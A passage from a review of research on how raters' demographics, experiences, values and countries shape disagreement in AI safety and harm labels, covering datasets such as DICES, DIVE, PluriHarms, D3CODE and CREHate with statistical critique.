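Prabhakaran and colleagues asked a different question of the DICES-350 raters: whether members of a group agree with one another more than they agree with outsiders. Their framework, GRASP, compares two quantities. In-group cohesion is agreement among the group's members, which they measure with Krippendorff's alpha. Cross-group cohesion is a similar chance-corrected measure that pairs each member with people outside the group. The group association index (GAI) is the ratio of the two:

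GAI = in-group cohesion / cross-group cohesion

A GAI of 1 means that belonging to the group makes no difference to agreement. A value above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders, and a value below 1 means the reverse. The index doesn't measure whether a group's ratings are stricter or more lenient than those of outsiders.

| Group | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | GAI |
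|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

To test whether a GAI could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the GAI each time. The GAI was not significant for men or women as a whole, or for any age group, but it was significant for all five combinations of race and gender in the table. Because some groups will appear significant by chance when many are tested, the researchers then corrected for the number of tests. Only the GAI for White men remained significant, and it is based on nine raters, who chose "safe" nearly three times as often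 as "unsafe".

The low figure for Asian women may come from the breadth of the category. GRASP puts all Asian raters together, whereas Homan and colleagues separated East Asian from South Asian raters and found that women in the two groups seemed to lean in opposite directions. Combining them would produce little agreement even if the women within each group agreed well with one another.

How racial groups compare on agreement also depends on the measure. White raters' alpha of 0.145 is one of the lowest of any racial group. Yet when Aroyo and colleagues measured agreement as the share of raters choosing the most popular answer, White raters agreed most. One likely reason is that alpha tends to be low when most labels are the same, as they are for a group that usually says "safe."

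Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest using the highest GAI in each set of groups to decide which traits to prioritise when recruiting raters. On DICES-350, this favours race combined with gender, because the nine White men have the highest GAI. But GAI varies more by chance in small groups, so the highest value among ten small groups will tend to exceed the higher value from two large ones even if demographics have no effect.

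### The same design applied to images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to AI-generated images with a dataset called DIVE. They crossed two genders, three generations and five ethnicities to make 30 groups, then recruited 23 to 25 people for each, which avoided the near-empty combinations in DICES-350. The final pool of 637 raters judged the harm in 1,000 prompt-image pairs on a five-point scale.

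Groups differed modestly in their scores. The probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for a Black rater compared with a White rater, and only 0.503 for the two generations that differed most. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the study, gives average scores of 1.2 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters on a scale from 0 to 4.

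These figures are based on how harmful raters themselves found an image. When they judged how harmful other people would find it, the probabilities fell to 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for race. Some of the difference between groups thus depends on whether raters report their own reaction or estimate other people's.

Black raters had a GAI of 1.12 overall, but it was about 1.4 for Black raters in Generation Z and 1.3 for Black millennials. All three results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Grouping raters by both race and age therefore shows differences that race alone would miss, and the evidence for this is stronger than in DICES.

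Overall agreement was low, at 0.24. That figure probably overstates disagreement about typical images, because the team chose ones that had divided earlier raters. DIVE is also no better than DICES for individual items, because each rater saw only about 50 images, so each of the 30 groups supplied roughly one rating per image.

### Weak points of the design

Removing unreliable raters is risky in any study of dissent. According to Homan and colleagues, the team flagged people who worked unusually fast or slowly, kept giving the same answer, or disagreed with other raters unusually often. Someone inspected each flagged person's answers before removing anyone. Haste is a good reason to discard a rater, but frequent disagreement is what DICES was meant to study. A conscientious rater could have been flagged just for holding rare views.

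The filter didn't affect all groups equally. It removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women, and 6 of 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. The men may have been more careless, but any comparison between men and women in the filtered data depends partly on whether the right raters were removed. The released dataset includes the removed raters, so other researchers can repeat an analysis with and without them.

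The dataset is also limited to 350 conversations. With three raters per conversation, the same 43,050 ratings could have covered 14,350. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set might reveal disagreements that depend more on the content. About 77 of the conversations (22%) are about race, and far fewer are about other subjects, so a study of medical advice could use only about 25.

The conversations are also dated. LaMDA's replies were short, and some failed because the model didn't understand the user, as in the lynching-tree example. Newer chatbots write longer answers and are more likely to recognise such a reference. Raters may disagree differently about a detailed reply that is mostly sensible but contains one questionable paragraph. DICES can't show whether its demographic differences would also appear in ratings of newer chatbots.

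Demographics may matter less in DICES-350 than in comparable datasets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) used regression to predict ratings from raters' demographics in five datasets. The largest coefficient in DICES-350 was 0.56, for race. The largest coefficients in the other four were 1.35 for age in a dataset on offensiveness, 1.43 for race in one on politeness, 2.06 for age in one on toxicity, and 2.53 for age in one on conversations between doctors and patients.

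Krippendorff's alpha among all 123 DICES raters was 0.24, so they disagreed a great deal, but mostly not by demographic category. The comparison is rough because the size of a coefficient depends on the rating scale, and DICES allows only three verdicts. The largest coefficient may also come from a small group and be mostly noise.

*Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) supports the same reading with a different method. It found that most items in both DICES samples were not polarised, meaning raters didn't split into opposing camps, while two datasets on toxicity and hate speech contained many polarised items. The subject matter may explain the difference. Hate speech targets a group, and members of that group have a reason to react alike. Many DICES conversations are banter that threatens nobody in particular, and a rater's generation or race gives little reason to expect a particular verdict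 on them.

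## Experience, beliefs and individual differences among raters

Two people of the same age, gender and race may judge a conversation differently because one has suffered online abuse, holds strong religious beliefs or gives harsh scores. Some studies have measured such experiences and beliefs alongside demographics. So far, all these traits together explain only a small part of the disagreement about harm.

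### Experience and beliefs in ratings of online comments

The early evidence comes from social media comments. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, had 17,280 crowdworkers in the United States rate 20 comments each from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, and the researchers deliberately included many comments of the kind that had divided raters in a pilot. The five raters disagreed in some way on 85% of the comments.

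The researchers then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a rater would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other measured traits constant. Raters who had been targets of toxic content had 1.48 times the odds of those who had not. If a rater with no such experience would flag 30% of comments, an otherwise similar rater who had been a target would flag about 39%. Raters who had witnessed toxic content had lower odds, at 0.78 times those of raters who had not. Kumar and colleagues suggest that targets sympathise with the people under attack, while witnesses compare each comment with worse ones they have seen. But they asked about both experiences after the rating task, so the comments may have influenced raters' answers.

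Politics made almost no difference. Conservatives had 1.02 times the odds of liberals, a difference that was not statistically significant. One possible reason is that political differences depend on the text. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies of how raters' identities and beliefs, including their views on racism and free speech, relate to their toxicity ratings. Raters who were conservative, or who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to see less toxicity in anti-Black language and more in posts written in African American English. In a mixed set of posts, these tendencies would partly cancel out, and politics would seem not to matter.

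Results like these show that a trait is associated with ratings, but not how much of the disagreement it explains. With 17,280 raters, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Hu and Collier (2024) point out in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* that many earlier studies did not calculate the overall share of variance that raters' traits explain.

### PluriHarms

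For *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests to an AI assistant, at levels ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. From these they chose 150 prompts, 64% of them from the middle three levels. One of the most disputed prompts was a request for the objects that academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm.

A hundred people in the United States rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, assuming the assistant would answer helpfully and accurately. The researchers set 0 as a question about the weather in Seattle and 100 as a request for help with trafficking children. Before rating, participants answered 60 questions about their values, morals, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI. The researchers condensed the resulting 21 measures into three broad factors and added ten background traits, such as education,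 politics and experience of online toxicity.

Together, these traits explained about 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Adding interactions between traits, such as education combined with a caring outlook, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the prompts explained about 27%. Prompts involving child harm, self-harm or crime got higher ratings, while those involving psychological or social harm got lower ones. A model that included both prompt features and rater traits explained about 31%.

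Several traits worked differently in PluriHarms than in the study of online comments.

| Trait | Online comments (Kumar and colleagues) | Requests to an AI assistant (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of online toxicity | Targets flag more (odds ratio 1.48), witnesses less (0.78) | More experience, higher harm ratings |
| Education | Advanced degree: flag more than high school (1.37) | More education, lower ratings |
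| Gender | No significant difference | Men give lower ratings |
| Politics | No significant difference between conservatives and liberals | Liberals give lower ratings |
| Religion | Very important: flag more than not important (1.84) | Not selected |
| Sexual orientation or LGBTQ+ identity | LGBTQ+ raters flag more (1.64) | Not selected |
| Race or ethnicity | Minority raters flag slightly more (1.13) | Not selected |

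"Not selected" means that the statistical procedure, which drops predictors that add little, found no separate effect for that trait. Differences in the material being rated may explain some of the contrasts. Hostile comments often attack a group the rater may belong to, whereas many PluriHarms prompts ask for risky information. More educated raters may be more likely to see a question about self-harm research as legitimate. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the reversal for education is a reason not to assume a trait will have the same effect on a new kind of text.

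The result for race is only weak evidence that race doesn't matter, because most participants were White and Li and colleagues compared them with everyone else combined. That grouping may hide differences, since South Asian raters in DICES were stricter than White raters and East Asian raters were more lenient. Race appeared in six of the 21 significant interactions between a rater's traits and a prompt's features. For example, White raters gave somewhat more weight to child harm and less to sexual content. But none of the 21 effects was larger than 0.036 standard deviations, and some may be flukes because there were more than 800 possible pairs of traits and features.

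The 6.9% may also be too high. PluriHarms has 15,000 ratings but only 100 people, and the trait models, unlike those used for DICES, have no term for the individual rater. This makes the traits look more significant than they are. The model with interactions uses 24 predictors, and even 24 random predictors would be expected to explain about 24% of the differences between 100 raters' average scores. Choosing the best 24 from the 91 available traits and pairs of traits makes a good fit by chance even more likely.

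### How a small share of variance can change a verdict

Li and colleagues argue that their design limits how much traits can explain, because most of the variation lies between prompts. A rater's education is the same for all 150 prompts, so on its own it can only help explain why some people give higher scores on average. If such differences made up 15% of the variance, even a perfect set of traits could explain no more than that, and 2.3% would be about a sixth of the maximum. The paper doesn't report the actual limit. For the related task of labelling tweets as sexist or not, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92% of the variance to the tweets, which leaves 8% for demographics and error combined.

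Demographics still explain little when variation between items is excluded. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* applies multilevel models to eight datasets. On average, age, gender and, where available, ethnicity explained only 5.25% of the variance between raters. They explained 7.4% in DICES-990 and 8.9% in the image dataset DIVE. The design of PluriHarms may explain why its traits account for so little of the total variance, but it can't explain why demographics leave most differences between raters unexplained in these other datasets.

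Even so, 2.3% can change the verdict on a borderline prompt. Suppose differences between prompts make up 40% of the variance, ratings of any one prompt follow a bell curve, and a prompt's average rating falls exactly on a developer's line between safe and harmful. About 58% of raters whose traits predict a score one standard deviation above the average prediction would call that prompt harmful, compared with 42% of those one standard deviation below.

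Majority voting widens the gap. A panel of three raters from the stricter group would call the prompt harmful 62% of the time, compared with 38% for a panel from the more lenient group. With 101 raters per panel, the figures would be about 95% and 5%. But if the average rating were two standard deviations above the line, 99% of the stricter group and 96% of the more lenient group would call the prompt harmful, and both panels would almost certainly do the same.

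Real ratings show a similar pattern. In the analysis of eight datasets, accounting for cultural background also reduced the variance between raters by only about 5% on average. Yet in most of the datasets that allowed the comparison, around 10% of items would probably be judged unsafe by only one of up to four broad cultural groups. Under a stricter threshold, the overall share fell to about 3%.

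### Group averages and individual raters

A difference between groups may not help much to predict how any one member will rate harm. In DIVE, for example, women tended to give slightly higher harm scores than men, but guessing from gender which of two people was stricter about an image would still be wrong almost half the time. The ecological fallacy is the assumption that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

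*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether demographics help predict individual labels, using ratings from 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' participants. The basic model learned each person's rating habits from about 22 of their ratings. A second model added a component shared by everyone in the same demographic group, and a third did the same after randomly shuffling people among the groups.

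The models were no more accurate when given raters' real groups than when given randomly shuffled ones. On a 100-point scale, they scored 62.2 for women without group information, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with shuffled groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. None of the differences was statistically significant, including those for groups based on age, education or sexual orientation.

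This was a demanding test for demographics, because the model already had examples of each person's ratings. A developer recruiting new raters has no such examples. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) also tested a language model on people whose ratings it had never seen. The study used five datasets, including DICES-350, and gave the model each rater's age, gender, race and education. For new raters, this information made almost no difference.

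For raters whose earlier labels were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions, but an identification number improved them much more. Giving the model both was little better than giving it the number alone. Most of the improvement from demographics came from raters with a unique combination of traits. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model can learn her labeling habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

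The same problem makes it hard to interpret studies that measure many traits. *iNews* (2025) covers emotional reactions to news, not judgments of harm. The news content alone explained 13.1% of the variance in how strongly people reacted. Adding a long list of personal characteristics raised this to 28.6%, close to the 31.7% explained using each person's identity. The characteristics may explain the reactions well, or there may be so many that they nearly identify each person.

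Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge conflicting evidence from Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, who found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings while raters' identification numbers made them worse. The data or the type of model may explain the conflict. But Kumar and colleagues also found an advantage for individual information when they adjusted the cutoff of Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Personal cutoffs improved accuracy by 86%, compared with 22% for separate cutoffs for demographic groups.

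### Demographics as a proxy for values

If demographics predict individuals so poorly, developers might do better to choose raters by their values. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* accepts that moral values and individual habits predict safety labels better than demographics do, but argues that data on them is costly to collect at scale and that demographics can still be a useful proxy. The work it cites in support includes Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, although that research is about which chatbots people prefer, not what they consider harmful.

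Measuring the values of people already taking part need not be expensive. Li and colleagues fitted their 60 questions and all 150 ratings into a session with a median length of 65 minutes, at $15 an hour. Recruiting people by their values is harder, because a team that wanted equal numbers of traditional and untraditional raters would have to survey many people it never hired, whereas asking about age and gender takes two quick questions.

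The two sides are also partly discussing different tasks. Orlikowski and colleagues' results are good evidence against using a demographic profile to guess how one person will label one item, but weaker evidence against recruiting a mixed panel, because small average differences between groups can still change the majority label on borderline items. Orlikowski and colleagues also say that group membership can provide a starting estimate when nothing else is known.

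They also expect demographics to help more when the text is about the groups in question. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) reports better predictions on two toxicity datasets from a model that uses the demographics of both the rater and the people a text targets. Many requests to a chatbot don't target anyone, so demographics are likely to be a less useful proxy in those cases.

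A rater characteristic can predict ratings better than demographics do without explaining them better. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of toxicity ratings, found only two rater characteristics whose effects held up in all three parts of the data: whether the rater was happy to see the particular post and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Both are so close to the toxicity rating itself that they do little to explain it. Someone who wants a post removed will usually call it toxic, but that doesn't explain why two people disagree about removing it.

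### What survey regressions can't show

A regression can show that raters with more experience of online toxicity give higher harm ratings, but not why. Abuse may have made them more alert to danger, or they may have always been stricter and so count more of what they see online as toxic. PluriHarms participants answered the background questions before rating the prompts, so the prompts couldn't have influenced those answers, but stricter participants could still have reported more toxicity. A third factor could also be responsible. For instance, participants who weren't straight reported more experience of toxicity, so part of the apparent effect of experience may come from something else in their lives.

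Because traits overlap, it is also risky to rank them by importance from these results. In PluriHarms, conservatives tended to be more religious, with a correlation of 0.45. When two predictors overlap, the selection procedure may keep one and drop the other, so an apparent effect of politics could be an effect of religion. According to the paper's coding, the men in the sample were, unusually, more liberal than the women, which contradicts the paper's text. With only 100 people, a chance pattern like this could affect the estimates for both gender and politics.

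Some relevant traits may not have been measured. A nurse and an accountant may read a question about drug doses differently, and two people with the same opinion may use a 100-point scale differently. Li and colleagues also describe their three psychological factors, which are crude summaries, as only weakly interpretable. Values could therefore still explain a lot, even though the measured traits explain little.

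Not all the variation that the traits leave unexplained reflects stable personal views. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the scores that individual PluriHarms raters gave to similar prompts, looking for differences that are too large, or in the wrong direction, for the change in wording to justify. Such differences could mean that people were making up an opinion on the spot, but a small change in wording may also matter to one rater and not to another. Each person rated each prompt only once, so the data can't separate a firm but unusual opinion from a passing one. Researchers could separate them by giving the same people the same prompts again some weeks later.

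## Differences between countries and cultures

The raters in PluriHarms, in DICES-350 and in Kumar and colleagues' study of online comments all lived in the United States, so none of these studies could detect assumptions about harm that Americans share but people elsewhere don't. Studies with raters from several countries can, but most of them cover social media text rather than chatbot replies.

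### Harmful topics and hateful posts

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 internet users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Participants rated how upsetting they found topics from a list of 66, rather than individual messages. In every country, perceived severity rose exponentially from the mildest topics to the worst, but the countries differed significantly in which topics they ranked as worse. A developer can't correct for this by treating one country's raters as stricter about everything, because they may be stricter about one harm and more lenient about another.

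Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, compared verdicts on actual posts. For their dataset, CREHate, 1,061 people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled 1,580 English posts as hate or non-hate, after reading a definition and examples. The researchers took 980 of the posts from an older, mostly American dataset and collected the rest from Reddit and YouTube in the other four countries. Five people from each country labelled each post, and the majority label counted as that country's verdict.

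All five countries gave the same verdict on 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. One comment contained a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Most raters in Australia, Britain and South Africa called it hate, but most in Singapore and the United States did not, perhaps because they didn't know the word.

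Most of this disagreement has little to do with nationality. Lee and colleagues also drew random panels of five labels from the 25 on each post, regardless of country, and two such panels agreed on only about 81% of posts. An average pair of countries disagreed on 21% of posts, so nationality accounts for about two of those 21 percentage points. If five random panels split four to one and three to two in the same proportions as the countries did, they would be unanimous on about 61% of posts, compared with 56.2% for the five countries.

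Singapore is the exception, since its agreement with South Africa was about seven points below that of random panels. But its raters were also the only ones who came from a platform called Tictag. The Australian, British and South African raters came from Prolific and the Americans from Mechanical Turk. If Tictag's users are younger or less careful than the others, the result would look like a cultural difference. Singapore's raters also agreed least with one another (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.344, compared with 0.462 in the United States), so their majority vote is a less stable measure of the country's view. The platform can't explain everything, however, because American and British verdicts were among the most similar despite coming from different platforms.

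Two of the researchers read 400 of the disputed posts and attributed 44.3% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 37.5% to subjectivity, such as raters' opinions on divisive topics. Raters who miss a joke may give the same label as raters who find it acceptable, but only the second group has a different standard of harm.

### Offensiveness in 21 countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger project that covered 21 countries in eight world regions. In it, 4,309 people rated 4,554 English social media comments on a five-point scale of offensiveness, and at least three people from every region rated each comment. The researchers chose half of the comments because they were likely to divide raters, and another 40% because they mentioned groups defined by religion, gender or sexual orientation.

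The same team compared the regions in a companion paper, *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023). Average scores were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam), both at 0.80. Differences were significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina each averaged above 1.2, while China averaged below 0.6.

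The regional differences persisted when the researchers controlled for age, gender and socio-economic status one at a time, but a combination of these traits could still explain part of the gap. The result for China is based on only 176 people, and about two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, a larger share than in any other country. Davani and colleagues warn that this result may reflect that particular pool of raters, but the regions still differed when they left China out.

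Individuals differed much more than countries did. Differences between individual raters made up 39.5% of the variance in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. The highest and lowest regions differed by 0.39 points, only about 0.3 standard deviations of the ratings within a region.

Raters from the same region didn't agree much with one another either. In *D3CODE*, chance-corrected agreement within regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.14. The group association index, which compares agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders, was highest for Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31). It was 1.00 for the Sinosphere, so raters there agreed with one another no more than with outsiders. The Sinosphere category may be too broad, since it includes both Chinese and Vietnamese raters.

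Comments that mentioned social groups produced the most disagreement between regions, but the regions didn't always divide along stereotypical lines. One comment was about whether Americans' growing support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Overall, raters in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American pools judged it offensive, while raters in Oceania, the Sinosphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe judged it not offensive.

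Language may account for some of these differences. All the comments were in English, and the researchers accepted only people who described themselves as fluent. Yet raters in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in Sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. It seems unlikely that raters in the latter two regions understood American internet comments better than Americans did. They may have been more reluctant to admit confusion and guessed more often instead. Those guesses would still affect the comparison of offensiveness, because the researchers could remove only the "I do not understand" answers.

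The fluency requirement also excluded most of the population in many of these countries. People in Egypt or Brazil who read English well probably differ from others in their country in education, income and time spent on foreign websites. Translating the comments would let people who aren't fluent in English take part, but could make an insult milder or harsher.

### Does a definition narrow the gap?

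Davani and colleagues tested whether regions differ because people define "offensive" differently. They gave half of the raters a definition of extremely offensive language: profanity, or strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language, expressed with fighting or hurtful words to insult a person or group. The other half used their own judgment.

The regions differed whether or not raters had the definition, but they differed less when raters had it. The F statistic, which compares variation between regions with variation within them, was 18.95 without the definition and 15.22 with it, about a fifth lower. The paper doesn't report a test of whether the two values differ by more than chance, so the narrowing is uncertain.

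The definition also gave raters little guidance. It described only the top of the scale, so raters had to decide for themselves what counts as slightly or moderately offensive, and people in different countries may apply "strongly impolite" differently. A detailed policy with examples at every level might narrow the gap more, though this study can't show by how much.

### Moral values

After rating the comments, participants completed a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality, authority, loyalty and purity. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. They found that care (concern about physical and emotional harm to others) and purity (concern about bodily and spiritual contamination) accounted for part of the regional difference.

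The clearest results came from differences between raters in the same country. Raters who scored one point above their country's average on care gave offensiveness scores 0.14 points higher, and those who scored one point above it on purity gave scores 0.05 points higher. Neither country average had a significant effect. But the estimate for a country's average level of care was 0.27, larger than the within-country estimate, and 21 countries are too few to measure such an effect precisely, so national differences in care could still matter.

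Mediation analysis can't show that moral values caused the ratings. Something else, such as religious upbringing, could have shaped both. Raters also answered the questions after rating the comments, as in Kumar and colleagues' study, so the comments may have influenced their answers.

Grouping raters by moral values instead of region didn't reliably bring together people who agreed. *D3CODE* sorted raters with similar moral profiles into six clusters. One cluster had a group association index of 1.46, higher than any region, but another had only 0.75. The other four were close to 1.

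### Cultural zones in eight datasets

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* combines several of these datasets to test whether culture matters after accounting for demographics. Its researchers, two of them from Google DeepMind, screened 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that reported both demographics and geography. Five are D3CODE, CREHate, DICES-990, the image dataset DIVE and Jiang and colleagues' survey. The other three are NLPositionality, on hate speech; CulturalFrames, on stereotypes in generated images; and PRISM, in which people rated their own conversations with chatbots.

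The meta-analysis measures culture with the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes to subjects such as religion, family and politics. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found that two scales account for more than 70% of the differences between countries. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression, which includes tolerance and political participation. A cultural zone is a group of countries with similar positions on these scales and some shared history. Zones don't always follow geography. The Latin American zone, for example, includes the Philippines.

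The researchers assigned each rater to a zone, preferring country of birth or longest residence over current residence where a dataset recorded it. They then fitted a series of multilevel models, which in simplified form are:

rating = baseline + rater + item + error

rating = baseline + rater + item + demographics + error

rating = baseline + rater + item + demographics + zone + error

The models are nested, meaning each contains all the terms of the one before. If the third fits significantly better than the second, zone explains some variation that age, gender and ethnicity don't. The researchers also fitted a model with zone but no demographics. The table shows how much zone reduced the unexplained variance between raters.

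| Dataset | Raters analysed | Did zones rate the same items? | Zone alone | Zone added to demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | 379 | No | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | 119 | Yes | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | Yes | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1,416 | Yes | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| DIVE | 636 | Yes, but not balanced by zone | 2.6% | None |
| NLPositionality | 505 | Yes, but 97% of raters from one zone | 1.7% (not significant) | 2.1% (not significant) |
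| PRISM | 1,303 | No | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| CREHate | 1,039 | Yes | 0.4% (not significant) | 1.1% |

Zone improved predictions beyond demographics in six datasets, all except DIVE and NLPositionality. Zone alone gave an average reduction of about 5%, which falls to about 3% without CulturalFrames.

The CulturalFrames result is also the hardest to interpret, because raters from each culture judged their own set of images. A zone could appear stricter simply because its images contained more stereotypes. PRISM has a similar problem, because each participant rated only their own conversations. That leaves four datasets in which people from different zones judged the same material and zone added something beyond demographics. In DICES-990, zone is equivalent to whether a rater lives in the United States or India.

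The models may also understate cultural differences, because opposite tendencies can cancel out. For example, raters in one zone might be stricter about blasphemy but more lenient about violence. Jiang and colleagues found that countries rank harms differently, which suggests that this happens. Opposite tendencies may also have cancelled out for politics in Kumar and colleagues' study.

### Items that only one culture calls unsafe

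The researchers therefore also looked for individual items on which cultures disagreed. They used the two value scales to divide countries into four quadrants, such as "traditional and survival" or "secular and self-expression". They counted an item as culturally sensitive if raters from exactly one quadrant would probably judge it unsafe.

For each quadrant, the method estimates H, the probability that most people there would call the item unsafe. It starts from the assumption that every possible share of unsafe votes is equally likely, then updates this with the actual votes. The sensitivity score for a quadrant is:

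S = H × (1 − H₁) × (1 − H₂) × …

H₁, H₂ and so on are the probabilities for the other quadrants. A score above 0.5 flags the item. For example, CREHate includes a post praising Uganda for resisting "violent homosexuality". In the secular, self-expression quadrant, 11 of 15 raters called it hateful, which gives an H of 0.96. Only one of five did so in the secular, survival quadrant, which gives 0.11. With these two quadrants alone, the score is 0.96 × 0.89, or about 0.86.

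Between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were flagged in five of the six datasets that allowed the calculation, although one of these had only nine usable items. The meta-analysis concludes, based on several assumptions, that a team without enough cultural diversity would wrongly label about 10% of items as safe.

It treats the stricter quadrant as right, even when raters in every other quadrant consider the item safe. The researchers acknowledge that always siding with the stricter group could lead to over-refusal or censorship. On most rating scales, they counted any score above "completely safe" as a vote for unsafe, so a comment counted as unsafe if a majority found it even slightly offensive.

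The 10% also combines the mistakes of different teams, and no single team would make all of them. In D3CODE, a team with no raters from the traditional, survival quadrant would miss 289 of the 4,453 usable comments, or 6.5%, while one with none from the secular, survival quadrant would miss only 12.

The paper's conclusion describes the 10% as a share of unsafe items, but it is a share of all usable items. In DICES-990, the method flagged 130 of 990 conversations, or about 13%. At most 350 conversations were probably unsafe to either quadrant, so the method flagged at least 37% of those.

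Chance is a more serious problem, because the method includes any quadrant with at least three raters. If two quadrants have three raters each, the method flags an item when two people in one quadrant call it unsafe and nobody in the other does. If either of those two people had called it safe, the method would not have flagged it.

Larger panels reduce false alarms but don't eliminate them. Suppose 30% of people in every quadrant would call a post hateful, so culture makes no difference. With CREHate's panels, which have about 15 raters per post in one quadrant and five in each of two others, the method would still flag the post about 15% of the time. If only 10% of people everywhere would call it hateful, the rate would fall below 2%. Some of the 11.1% of CREHate posts that the method flagged must therefore be false alarms, but the number depends on how many posts divide people within every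 quadrant.

Jiang and colleagues' survey is much less vulnerable to this problem because it has about 740 raters per topic, and the method flagged only two of its 66 topics. The comparison with the other datasets is imperfect, because topics are broader than posts and the researchers had to set a higher bar for "unsafe" for the survey. But flagged items also became much rarer in the other datasets when the researchers required stronger evidence. At a threshold of 0.8, the average rate across all six datasets was 1.4%. A stricter threshold removes real cultural differences along with false alarms, so the true rate remains unknown.

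### Conversations with chatbots

Only two of the eight datasets contain conversations with chatbots, and neither has people from many countries judging the same ones. In DICES-990, raters judged the same conversations but came from only two countries. In PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, the people whose ratings the meta-analysis used were born in 69 countries and lived in 34. But each conversation has one rating, from the person who held it, so nobody can tell whether a participant in another country would have found the same answer unsafe.

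PRISM provides only weak evidence that culture affects safety ratings. Cultural zone explained 1.4% of the variance between raters, and the broader quadrants had no significant effect. Participants may have differed little in their standards, or they may have avoided subjects that would have revealed a difference, since they chose what to talk about.

Community Alignment, a dataset published in 2025, isn't among the eight. The meta-analysis cites it as evidence that AI systems don't match the values of people around the world, and as a precedent for grouping raters by value quadrant. But a mismatch in values isn't a disagreement about harm, so this evidence doesn't help estimate how often raters from different countries would give the same reply different safety labels.

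The Aya red-teaming dataset separates global harms, which people would recognise almost anywhere, from local ones, which depend on a place's history or customs. This distinction matters when choosing raters. People from many countries can judge a request for bomb-making instructions, but a joke about a local ethnic group may seem harmless to anyone who doesn't know the stereotype behind it. Outsiders who label such a joke safe may share the local raters' values but not know the stereotype.

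In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised an exercise on local harms with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 participants in nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes, in English and in regional languages. The models were Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

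IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that the organisers and participants identified the three main bias concerns in each country before the testing. Specialists in culture and language then looked for stereotypes about social groups in their own countries. This is a good way to find harms that an American panel might never think to test. It doesn't measure disagreement between countries, because that would require people in several countries to judge the same replies.

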